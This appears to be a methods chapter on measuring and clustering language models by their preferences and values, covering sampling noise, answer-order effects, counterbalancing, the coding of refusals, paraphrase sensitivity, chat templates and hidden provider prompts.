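Repeated samples help even with benchmark scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which comes from using one set of questions out of many possible ones. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

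Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models answering each problem once must typically differ by about 8 percentage points to be reliably distinguishable. Averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so averaging could help more or less on questions about values.

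Some queries should go to new items rather than repeated samples, because repeated sampling doesn't reduce data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of items. A hundred samples of one question about tea can measure a model's preference in drinks well, but they don't measure its honesty. More samples make each entry in a model's profile more accurate, but making the profile more representative takes more items.

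The error bound that Acharyya and colleagues proved for model maps shows the same division. The number of items, *m*, appears only in the first term, K·n/√(m·r). The second term, Γ/r, depends on the number of samples per item, *r*, and corresponds to the noise floor. For one-word answers, the variation that Γ limits equals 1 − Σp². If the number of samples stays fixed, each new item adds another poorly estimated average. The researchers point out that analysts often increase only the items or only the samples to save money, and they leave the best balance between the two as an open question.

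An earlier experiment appears to favour adding items over adding samples per item. In *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) made ten "models" from one Llama 3 model by giving each its own sentence about the statistician R. A. Fisher, placed before every question. They asked up to 174 questions about Fisher, up to 50 times each, and compared maps made from less data with the map made from all of it. Adding questions improved the maps more than adding samples did.

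There are two reasons not to generalise from this result. First, the reference map used all 174 questions, so a map from a few questions was bound to differ from it, however many samples each question had. Second, all ten models had the same weights, so their noise floors were probably similar, and few samples do the least harm when noise floors are similar. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues note that the best balance depends on how variable the responses are. Their proofs that the maps approach the true one all require the number of samples to grow without limit.

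When some models' answers vary more than others', the number of samples per item becomes more important relative to the number of items. Suppose an analyst used PhyloLM's 4,096 requests to sample 4,096 two-option items once each, all like the worked example. The average squared distance would be about 0.84 between two runs of the repeated model and about 0.46 between the two different models, so the analyst would almost certainly get the order wrong and place the different models closer together. Using the same number of requests for 128 items with 32 samples each would almost always give the right order.

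The formula also gives a rough guide to how many samples are enough. The noise equals the true squared distance when

**n = (1 − Σp² + 1 − Σq²) / true squared distance.**

If two models choose the first of two options with probabilities near 0.7 that differ by 0.1, the true squared distance between them is 0.02, and the noise equals that distance at about 42 samples per item. If the probabilities differ by only 0.05, the number is about 168, because halving the difference quadruples the samples needed. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the true squared distance takes ten times as many samples in each case. An analyst can use fewer samples by estimating the noise and subtracting it, but the estimate requires at least two samples of each item, so a study with one response per prompt cannot make it from its own data.

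## Answer order and answer format

Taking more samples can't distinguish a model's preference from a tendency to pick the first option. An *order effect* is a change in a model's answer caused by the position or label of the options. Order effects can cause false merges and false splits, and so can the choice of answer scale, the lack of a neutral option and the way an analyst codes refusals.

### Order effects on the log-odds scale

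Suppose a model answers an item that offers tea and coffee, and chooses tea with probability p. Its log-odds for tea are log(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50% and positive above it. Let u be the log-odds for tea if order made no difference, and suppose that coming first adds a constant d to an option's log-odds. The log-odds for tea are then u + d when tea comes first and u − d when coffee comes first.

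The table shows two models with opposite preferences, u = +0.5 and u = −0.5, and the same order effect, d = 3.

| Probability of choosing tea | Model with u = +0.5 | Model with u = −0.5 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No order effect | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Tea first | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Coffee first | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Average of the log-odds, converted back | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

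If an analyst always lists tea first, both models nearly always choose tea, which produces a false merge. Averaging the probabilities from both orders puts each model on the correct side of 50% but shrinks the gap between them to a fifth of its true size. Averaging the log-odds instead avoids the false merge and recovers the full gap. The first model's log-odds are 3.5 and −2.5, which average 0.5, and the second's are 2.5 and −3.5, which average −0.5. Half the difference between a model's two values is its order effect, which is 3 for both models.

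Order effects can also point in opposite directions. If two models have u = 0.5, but one has d = 3 and the other d = −3, they choose tea 97% and 8% of the time when tea comes first, which is a false split. Some older models differed this much. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time when judging film summaries, and Llama 3.1 70B picked it 92% of the time when judging product descriptions.

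A fixed answer order can distort a whole benchmark if the same kind of answer usually occupies the same slot. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models 224 two-option scenarios about cultural values, always in one order. The answer that raised a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 items whose direction they could classify. They acknowledge that a preference for one slot would therefore shift a model's whole score. For example, two models with no preference based on the answers' content would score about 0.60 and 0.40 if one leaned toward the second option by 0.5 in log-odds and the other leaned equally toward the first.

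Didenko and colleagues found that the models' ranking stayed much the same across topics, roles, languages and temperatures. This is good evidence that the scores measure something stable about each model, but that could be a tendency to choose the second option. Their pilot study found no substantial order effects, though its records don't include the number of items or the size of the effects.

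### Where the correction breaks down

Averaging log-odds fails when a model gives the same answer every time. A model that chooses tea 97% of the time will choose it in all ten samples about three times out of four, and the log-odds of ten out of ten are infinite. A common remedy is to add half an answer to each option's count, so that ten out of ten becomes log(10.5/0.5), or about 3.0. But if the model picks the first option in every sample under both orders, the two values are 3.0 and −3.0, which average to zero. The analyst would record indifference, although the model might have any preference weaker than its order effect. Greedy decoding produces this result on every item where the order effect is stronger than the preference.

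Strong order effects also make the estimate noisier, because log-odds are hard to measure when the probability is near 0 or 1. With d = 3, estimating u for the model with u = 0.5 takes nearly six times as many samples as it would take to reach the same precision with no order effect.

If an order effect varies from item to item, estimating d on a few items and subtracting it from the rest introduces errors. Asking every item in both orders avoids this, because the analyst can then measure d separately for each item. A method called PriDe takes a shortcut of the first kind. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes it as rearranging the options on a small number of items to estimate a model's bias toward each label, then using that estimate to correct the remaining items.

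The shortcut is risky for questions about preferences. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, one model favored the second statement by about 0.036 in probability in one study and showed almost no bias in another, although about 9% of its choices flipped in both. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was concentrated in pairs with similar utilities. A single d estimated from easy choices would then be too small for the close ones. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) points out that opposite effects on different items can cancel, so an average bias of zero doesn't rule out bias on individual items.

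### One model in two clusters

Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, measured how much shuffling the answer options changes a model's responses. They gave six models the 24 questions of the Values Survey Module, Geert Hofstede's questionnaire on national cultures. Each model answered as 54 simulated people who differed in nationality, age and gender, and the researchers averaged ten answers to each question. They then repeated the survey with the options in a different order, keeping each option's number attached to its text. This gave two sets of 54 profiles per model.

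They used two measures of the separation between the two sets. The *Davies–Bouldin index* is the sum of the average spreads within each set divided by the distance between their centres, so lower values mean clearer separation. The *silhouette score* compares each profile's distance from its own set with its distance from the other. It approaches 1 when the sets are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the model's average answers in the two orders.

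| Model | Davies–Bouldin index | Silhouette score | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.837 | 0.169 | 0.894 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.694 | 0.205 | 0.861 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.658 | 0.572 | 0.938 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.981 | 0.409 | 0.718 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.825 | 0.478 | 0.922 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.876 |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the sets formed clusters but were not distinctly separate. The separation is still a concern for someone building a tree, because a program told to find two clusters among Mixtral's 108 profiles would probably divide them largely by option order.

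Llama 2 70B had the highest correlation between orders and the second-clearest separation. These results are compatible because the correlation measures whether the same questions get high and low answers in both orders, while the cluster scores compare the shift between orders with the spread within each set. Llama 2 70B's scores varied less than half as much between simulated nationalities as those of Llama 2 7B, so a shift stood out more. A high correlation between two formats therefore doesn't rule out a false split.

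### Reversed scales and numbered answers

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested two further changes that don't alter a question's meaning, using 180 questions with four-point scales from international opinion surveys. First, they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "very important" in one version of a question about the importance of religion and "not at all important" in another. Second, they varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of its answer. They ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large three times each at temperature 0.

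Changing the format significantly shifted all five models' answers. Khan and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation of the average human answers from 15 countries, which was 0.114. The shifts were often larger, so changing the format could move a model's answers by more than countries typically differ.

The researchers also asked the models to compare job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to suggest opposite cultural values. Changing the rating scale between four, five and six points shifted the ratings significantly on five of six cultural dimensions, though by less than 0.09. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had much larger effects on some dimensions and almost none on others.

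These results are strong evidence against inferring a model's nationality or culture from one version of a survey. They are weaker evidence about groupings of models, because the benchmark is the difference between countries rather than between models. Also, a shift common to all five models would leave the distances between them unchanged.

Order effects vary among newer models. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes whose models include Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, also reversed the options. Models' average scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 when they chose from a list and 0.73 when they answered freely, and the overall average moved by only 0.03. Most models would keep roughly the same rank, but models with close scores could swap places. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found small order effects in most of its six models. The exception, GPT-5 mini, favoured the first-listed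 option by up to 16 percentage points when restating its answer freely and the last by up to 23 points when answering yes or no, so a correction estimated in one format would have increased the bias in the other.

Small models can still be very sensitive to answer order. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved Phi-3-mini's average answers by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1. Order effects thus seem to have shrunk in many models since 2025 without disappearing. This creates a problem for groupings, because in a tree that mixes old and new models, or large and small ones, a fixed order distorts some profiles much more than others.

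### Eliciting utilities with forced choices

The best-known grouping of models by their values comes from *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and showed pairs of them to 23 models. They asked each model which of the two states of the world it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". For most experiments, they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1. To account for order effects, they presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

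They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of preferring x to y is

**P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),**

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would be expensive, so the program starts with a random selection and then concentrates on outcomes that have similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. Each model's profile is its list of mean utilities. The finding that more capable models have more similar utilities comes from comparing these profiles by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists are proportional to each other and 0 when they are unrelated.

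When a model always answers "A", pooling its answers across both orders of the options counts it as choosing each outcome half the time. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the right result, because models use a fixed letter to express indifference. GPT-4o, for instance, chose "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but consistently chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000. Pooling also improved predictions of held-out choices across a wide range of models. Pooling matters for grouping models too. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" on close choices and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", so using only one order would have made them appear to disagree about values.

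A constant order effect would also produce this pattern. GPT-4o would answer "A" when its preference was weaker than d and follow the content when it was stronger. The car example therefore supports pooling the orders but can't distinguish true indifference from a weak preference hidden by the order effect. Two models with opposite weak preferences would both score near 50% on that pair, although comparisons with other outcomes can recover some of the difference.

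Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes to the prompt altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors and unusual punctuation, reworded the question, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after long software engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions, unlike randomly generated utilities. Utilities measured at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99.

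These checks make it very unlikely that the rankings are artifacts of English grammar or the letter "A". Zhou and Ackerman (2026) added support in a later replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven newer models in four subject areas, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

A high correlation between one model's results in two formats doesn't show that its distances from other models are reliable. Almost any model will rank saving a child above receiving $10, and such agreement raises every correlation. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model imitate politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98. To show that a format change is harmless, an analyst would have to compare the correlation between one model's results in the two formats with the correlations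 between different models.

### Neutral options and other formats

All of Mazeika and colleagues' variations forced the model to choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues tested what happens without the forced choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. They presented each pair in both orders, three times per order, at temperature 1. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

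The experiment tested one model and used rating scales to compare single lives, whereas the original study derived exchange rates from choices between different numbers of lives. The developer might also have trained the model to give the neutral answer. In that case, a forced choice could reveal a real bias that the neutral answer hides, which is roughly how Mazeika and colleagues interpret their exchange rates. Still, the result undermines the claim that forced choices show how the model would answer in general. Letting models reason before answering may have a similar effect to offering a neutral option. A forum thread, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, quotes Mazeika as saying that it brings the exchange rates "much closer to 1", where all lives count equally.

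A neutral option can also create groups. Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends". When ranking values in the abstract, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In concrete dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly chose a side, while variants of Mistral 3 8B were neutral nearly every time. If the profiles include neutral answers, the models will partly cluster by how readily they choose a side. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers to obtain rankings, but doing so leaves some models with too few answers to rank.

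*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) made the broadest comparison of formats. Hung tested eight models in five formats on 15 outcomes that bear on AI welfare, such as shutdown and loss of memory between conversations. One format was the forced choice from *Utility Engineering*, word for word. Another asked the model to predict its own choice, and a third asked directly for an exchange rate. In the last two, the model could earn points at a cost, described in numbers or words, and the score was the cost level at which it stopped.

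Forced choices agreed almost perfectly with self-predictions (a correlation of 0.99) but hardly at all with the two points tasks (0.01 and −0.29). Most of the variance that distinguished one model's ordering of the outcomes from another's (87.6%) changed with the format, and only 12.4% persisted across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the share that changed averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. Among the exceptions were models' attitudes to human oversight, which were consistent enough across formats to distinguish the models reliably.

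Hung could calculate these shares for only five models, because the others had too many missing answers. An error in the direction of one points task could also explain the negative correlation. The study still shows that utilities can be stable in one format and nearly unrelated to those in another. Hung also found that the formats changed the ordering of outcomes in ways all the models shared, which accounted for 29.7% of the total variance, compared with 2.7% for the differences between models that persisted across formats. Some of the similarity between models in a forced-choice study may therefore come from a common reaction to forced choice. This reaction is less likely to explain most of the similarity in *Utility Engineering*, whose outcomes ranged from a kayak to an asteroid impact and were probably much easier to rank.

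### Refusals and unparseable answers

Some replies contain no usable answer. The model may refuse, reach its length limit or write something the analyst's program can't interpret. How the analyst codes these replies can change the tree.

Suppose two frank models always answer, one choosing tea 90% of the time and the other choosing coffee 90% of the time. Two evasive models have the same preferences but refuse to answer 90% of the time. The table gives the distance between models under three coding rules, where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their answer frequencies.

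| Treatment of refusals | Same taste, one frank and one evasive | Opposite tastes, both evasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half a vote for each option | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| A third kind of answer | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Left out | 0 | 0.80 |

The first two rules put the evasive models in their own cluster even though their tastes are opposite. Leaving refusals out groups all four models by taste, but an evasive model's profile is then based on a tenth as many answers, so its noise floor is about three times higher. Leaving refusals out also assumes that the model's rare answers show what it would have said when it refused. Counting refusals as answers makes sense for a study of how models behave, but leaving them out makes more sense for a study of opinions.

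Zhong and colleagues coded unrecognisable answers as the middle option. In Chinese, 24% of Llama 2 13B's replies and 7% of Llama 2 7B's were unrecognisable, compared with at most 1% for the other models. Coding that many replies as neutral would have pulled both Llamas toward the middle, so the researchers had them reply in English. This avoided that artefact but gave the two models a different answer format from the rest.

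Missing answers were just as uneven in Hung's study. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63.3% of the time, and Hermes 3, which Nous Research built on Llama 3.1 70B, did so only 37.1% of the time. Nearly a third of Hermes's replies hit the configured length limit, which does not indicate a refusal. Hermes's profile had a correlation of just 0.05 with that of Llama 3.1 70B, even though the two share base weights. Further training may have changed Hermes's preferences, but a profile made mostly of noise would also correlate weakly. An analyst could wrongly conclude from the correlation alone that the models were unrelated.

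Removing every question that some model refuses also has a drawback. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded the questions that at least one model refused completely, including the one about respondents' left-right position, an obvious question for distinguishing political opinions.

Parsing programs can also record a refusal as an answer. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), GPT-5 sometimes declined to rate a norm for a particular society and offered a general estimate instead. A program that searches for any number would have recorded that estimate as the society's rating. Because of a separate fault, the study had initially recorded ratings for only 15.6% of 67,340 GPT-5 calls, and the researchers had already based hypotheses on the results. They could correct the data because they had saved every reply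 in full.

### A counterbalancing procedure

Counterbalancing means presenting each option equally often in each position. It costs nothing extra if the analyst divides the planned samples between the orders.

1. **Ask every item in both orders.** For 32 samples, use 16 in each order. This is better than choosing the order at random for each sample. For the model with u = 0.5 and d = 3, an exact split reduces the variance of the average frequency about fivefold. On rating scales, reverse the scale for half the samples. Didenko and colleagues ran most models 30 times per item in one order at temperature 0, where repeats were nearly identical, so 15 runs in each order would have added information at the same price.

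2. **Rotate longer lists.** With k options, use k orders, moving the first option to the end each time. *CCD-Bench* (2025) balanced ten options in a similar way and found little position bias left when it pooled 17 models, though opposite habits in different models could have cancelled. Rotate "no preference" and "prefer not to say" as well. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), position alone decided whether the model answered or abstained on 7.8% of items, although the overall abstention rate barely changed.

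3. **Vary the labels separately from the positions.** A model may favour the letter "A" rather than the first slot. Swap the letters in half of the samples within each order, or ask for the full text of the answer. Record the content of each choice along with its position and label.

4. **Estimate the preference and the order effect for each item.** Add half an answer to each option, convert the frequencies in each order to log-odds, and take the average for u and half the difference for d. If a model always picks the same slot, record that its preference is weaker than its order effect instead of treating it as exactly neutral. For rating scales, average the scores from the two directions after putting them on the same scale.

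5. **Report the order effects.** Didenko and colleagues suggest checks that need no correct answers. A model with no order effect will choose the first slot half the time across both orders, and its preferred option won't change when the order does. Report both the share of first-slot choices and the share of items that flip, since the first can be exactly half even when many items flip in opposite directions.

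6. **Group the models separately for each order.** Build one set of profiles from each order and check whether each model's nearest neighbour is its own profile from the other order. If it isn't, the order effect is larger than at least one difference between models, and the grouping needs the corrected estimates from step 4. Then repeat the grouping with a neutral option and with another treatment of refusals, and keep only the groups that appear each time.

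## Paraphrases, system prompts and chat templates

Counterbalancing deals with the order of the options, but the rest of the prompt also affects the answer. The analyst chooses the question's wording and any system prompt, and software adds a chat template that the analyst may never see. How much a change of wording distorts a grouping depends on whether every model receives the change and whether it affects them all alike.

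### Shared and model-specific effects

Suppose an analyst asks two models "Do you prefer tea or coffee?", and one chooses tea 60% of the time and the other 40%. The analyst then rephrases the question as "Would you rather have tea or coffee?"

| What happens | First model | Second model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models get the original wording | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both get the new wording, which adds 0.20 for each | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
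| Both get the new wording, which adds 0.20 for the second model only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only the second model gets the new wording, which would add 0.20 for either | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

A *shared effect* shifts both models' frequencies equally, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other, while a *model-specific effect* remains and here produces a false merge. The effect in the last row is shared, but it doesn't cancel because only one model received the new wording. If the analyst had given the new wording to the first model instead, the gap would have doubled to 0.40. In a larger study, all the models that received the new wording would shift in the same direction and could be grouped together despite having nothing else in common.

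The last two rows contain identical numbers but need different remedies. Giving every model the same wording fixes the last row, while a model-specific effect shrinks only when the analyst averages over several wordings. To see how fast it shrinks, write a model's frequency under one wording as u + s + e, where u is its average over all equivalent wordings, s is the shared effect and e is the model-specific effect. The gap between two models under the same wording is (u₁ − u₂) + (e₁ − e₂). If e has variance τ² and is independent between models and wordings, the expected squared gap over W wordings is

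**(u₁ − u₂)² + 2τ²/W.**

With τ = 0.10, two models with the same u typically look about 0.14 apart when tested with one wording and 0.05 apart when tested with eight.

When a shared effect is strong enough to push both models close to 0 or 1, it shrinks the gap between them instead of cancelling out. A strong order effect does the same.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much trivial formatting changes affected the models of the time. They varied the separators, capitals, spacing and numbering style in prompts for 53 tasks. The median difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of Llama 2 13B and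 Llama 2 70B led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. One common marking method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. With this method, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 on a science exam. It fell to 0.005 when another language model marked Gemma's written answers instead. The same change raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

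This is good evidence that newer models' average scores are fairly stable, but weaker evidence that distances are, because distances depend on individual answers. When people marked the answers to 300 of the questions, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the twelve templates and incorrectly under others. Like sampling noise, these changes largely offset each other in an average score but not in a distance. The benchmarks also contain only questions with correct answers, so the results may not apply to preferences.

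Personality questionnaires are closer to the questions used in value groupings. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave models two standard questionnaires with 71 five-point items in total. They shuffled the questions into 250 orders and, in a separate test, used 100 paraphrases of each question. The temperature was 0, and each model could see its earlier answers. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points when only the order of the questions changed.

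Compared with shuffling alone, paraphrasing didn't significantly change the variability of the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, but it increased that of the four larger ones. Four models are too few to establish that size was the cause, but the result is evidence against assuming that a large model will treat paraphrases as the same question. The standard deviations also combine effects shared across models with effects specific to each, so we can't tell from them how much of the variation would cancel when calculating the distance between two models.

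*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) allows a rough separation of the effect that prompt wording has on all models from its effect on particular ones. It measured how often three small models gave way under pressure, using a standard script and twelve alternatives by two writers, who finished them before seeing any responses. The alternatives lowered the rate by an average of 13.2 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22.3 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29.0 for a Qwen3 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Averaging these gives a shared effect of about −21.5 points, from which the models deviate by +8.3, −0.8 and −7.5 points respectively. Some of this deviation may come from the questions, since each model's rate was based on a different subset. But using only the standard script would have overstated all three models' susceptibility and distorted the differences between them.

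A single paraphrase can have a much larger effect. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested whether models choose an answer more often when the prompt endorses it. In Twi, a Ghanaian language, one paraphrase reduced how often Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer from 70.8% to 4.2%.

Repeating one prompt won't reveal how much a model's answers depend on the prompt's wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick 20 genes from the same data using two similar prompts. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they were given the same prompt, but their lists for the two prompts barely overlapped.

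Newer models thus seem less sensitive on questions with correct answers, at least in their average scores. The evidence on preferences is weaker and less encouraging, and most of it comes from small open-weight models. Some researchers assume the problem has gone. For example, *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) describes newer models as largely insensitive to phrasing, but tested the effect of phrasing only on four older ones.

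### Six families that looked identical

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families one dilemma in two wordings, 20 times each at a temperature of 0.1. Everyone must choose either A, which is safe, or B, which is fatal unless enough others choose it too. In the *individual* wording, you will survive if you choose A, but you will die if you choose B and fewer than half of people do the same. In the *collective* wording, those who choose B die if a majority chooses A, and "everyone will survive" if a majority chooses B.

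Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual wording and 68.8% with the collective one. The table gives the percentage for nine of the families. The last column excludes replies that chose neither option.

| Family | Individual wording | Collective wording | Collective, usable answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0 | 71.4 | 100 |
| Doubao | 0 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 37.5 | 42.9 |
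| Kimi | 0 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama | 0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT | 8.9 | 71.1 | 77.8 |
| Qwen | 4.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek | 25.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

With the individual wording, six families never chose B. A clustering program would put them at distance zero from one another and separate DeepSeek from them. With the collective wording, the same six ranged from 37.5% to 100%, and DeepSeek was only 2.5 points from Gemini. The individual wording had hidden the differences among the six families by pushing them all to 0%. Much of the wording effect was shared, but the increase ranged from 10 points for DeepSeek to 100 for Mistral, so comparing families would not have cancelled it out.

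The wordings are almost logically equivalent. If exactly half of people choose B, they live under the individual wording, while the collective wording leaves the outcome open. This hardly matters in a vote of all humanity, and the difference in emphasis matters more. Only the individual wording includes the fact that every living human must choose and a direct promise of safety for choosing A. Only the collective wording includes the fact that everyone can survive. Wang and Zhang made the emphasis differ on purpose, to study framing. In a grouping, the two versions are better treated as separate items than averaged as paraphrases, since a change in a model's answers between them may be a real feature of that model.

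The result also depends on whether unusable replies are counted. Wang and Zhang kept them in the total, which makes Claude, GPT and Qwen look almost identical at 71.4%, 71.1% and 70.7%. Without them, the figures are 100%, 77.8% and 70.7%, and Claude's nearest neighbour is Mistral. Of the Claude models' 280 replies to the collective wording, 80 were unusable, as many as if four of the 14 models had never made a choice.

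The family percentages are rough for two other reasons. At a temperature of 0.1, a model tends to give the same answer in all 20 trials, so a family's percentage mostly reflects how many of its models chose each answer, and DeepSeek had only three. Reasoning was also unevenly distributed. In the collective wording, models chose B in 25.4% of trials with visible reasoning and 81.1% of those without, so a family with more reasoning models could look less cooperative for that reason alone.

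### How prompt changes move models on a map

If the weights are public, an analyst can measure the effect of a prompt change without sampling any answers. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) took 10,000 prompts, each with a written response. For each of 552 models, they calculated the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce each exact response to its prompt. These 10,000 numbers are the model's position on the map.

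To compare two models, they subtract each model's own average from its list of log-probabilities, add up the squared differences between the two lists, and divide by twice the number of prompts. For models that aren't too different, this approximates the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With just two prompts, one model might have log-probabilities of −10 and −20 and another −12 and −18. After subtracting the averages, the lists are (5, −5) and (3, −3), and the distance is (4 + 4)/4 = 2. If a new prompt format adds 3 to both models' first number and 1 to their second, both lists change, but the distance is still 2 because the shared effect cancels.

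Oyama and colleagues then changed every prompt by adding "Let's think step by step", by repeating the whole prompt, or by doing both. The models moved in systematic directions. Adding the two separate shifts predicted the shift from both changes together with a median error of 6.2% of the altered model's distance from the average unaltered model. The changes in average log-probability were also nearly additive, with a correlation of 0.987 between predicted and actual values. If other edits behave this way, an analyst with three optional changes to a prompt could estimate the effects of all eight combinations from four runs.

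However, additivity doesn't guarantee that distances between models stay the same when the prompt changes. It means that the effects of two edits combine predictably within one model, but for shifts to cancel between models, the same edit must move them equally. Oyama and colleagues drew their map on the plane defined by the average shifts, so models that appear to move together may move differently outside that plane. They tested only edits that add text, not paraphrases, and they acknowledge that formatting choices may affect where models appear. Each model used its own chat template, so some of the distance between families may come from the templates.

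### What a chat template adds

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a chat template's markers follow the format used to train the model. A short program labels each message with a role, such as system, user or assistant, and joins the messages into one string for the model to continue.

The input strings differ between models even when the analyst types the same question. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes the chat templates of two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The table shows the string each would receive if a user asked about tea.

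| Part of the input | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | A marker for the start of the text | None |
| Standing instructions | None | "You are a helpful assistant." between markers for a system message |
| Question | "Do you prefer tea or coffee?" between markers for a user's message | The same words between different markers |
| Ending | Markers that open the assistant's reply | Different markers with the same purpose |

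Dream's software automatically adds the sentence about being helpful. An analyst who sent both models the same question and left the system prompt empty would therefore unknowingly give them different prompts. Printing the final string sent to each model reveals the difference.

If the template is missing, a chat model receives bare text and may continue it, perhaps by writing more questions, instead of answering. If the template belongs to another model family, its markers may be meaningless characters to the model, and the replies can ramble or fail to stop. Both faults produce more unusable answers, and models with the same fault may cluster together.

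*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that changing only the role label around a passage affected how readily models pointed out errors. Moving a question from the user's message to the system prompt is therefore a change of format, even if every word stays the same.

Templates can also change how varied the answers are. *The Price of Format* (2025) links chat templates to a loss of diversity. It compared the full template with one version that used meaningless markers and another that used plain labels such as "User". An analyst can use the same comparison to test whether a model responds to the special markers or just to the layout of a dialogue. If the template makes answers less varied, it also lowers the noise floor, as a lower temperature does.

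### Hidden provider prompts

Commercial providers may add text to the prompt that the analyst can't see. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) reports asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and getting the correct answer. When Willison added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French, so the hidden text was still there. Another user extracted what appeared to be the full text, which set the default level of detail to 3 out of 10. Willison thought the extracted text was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it.

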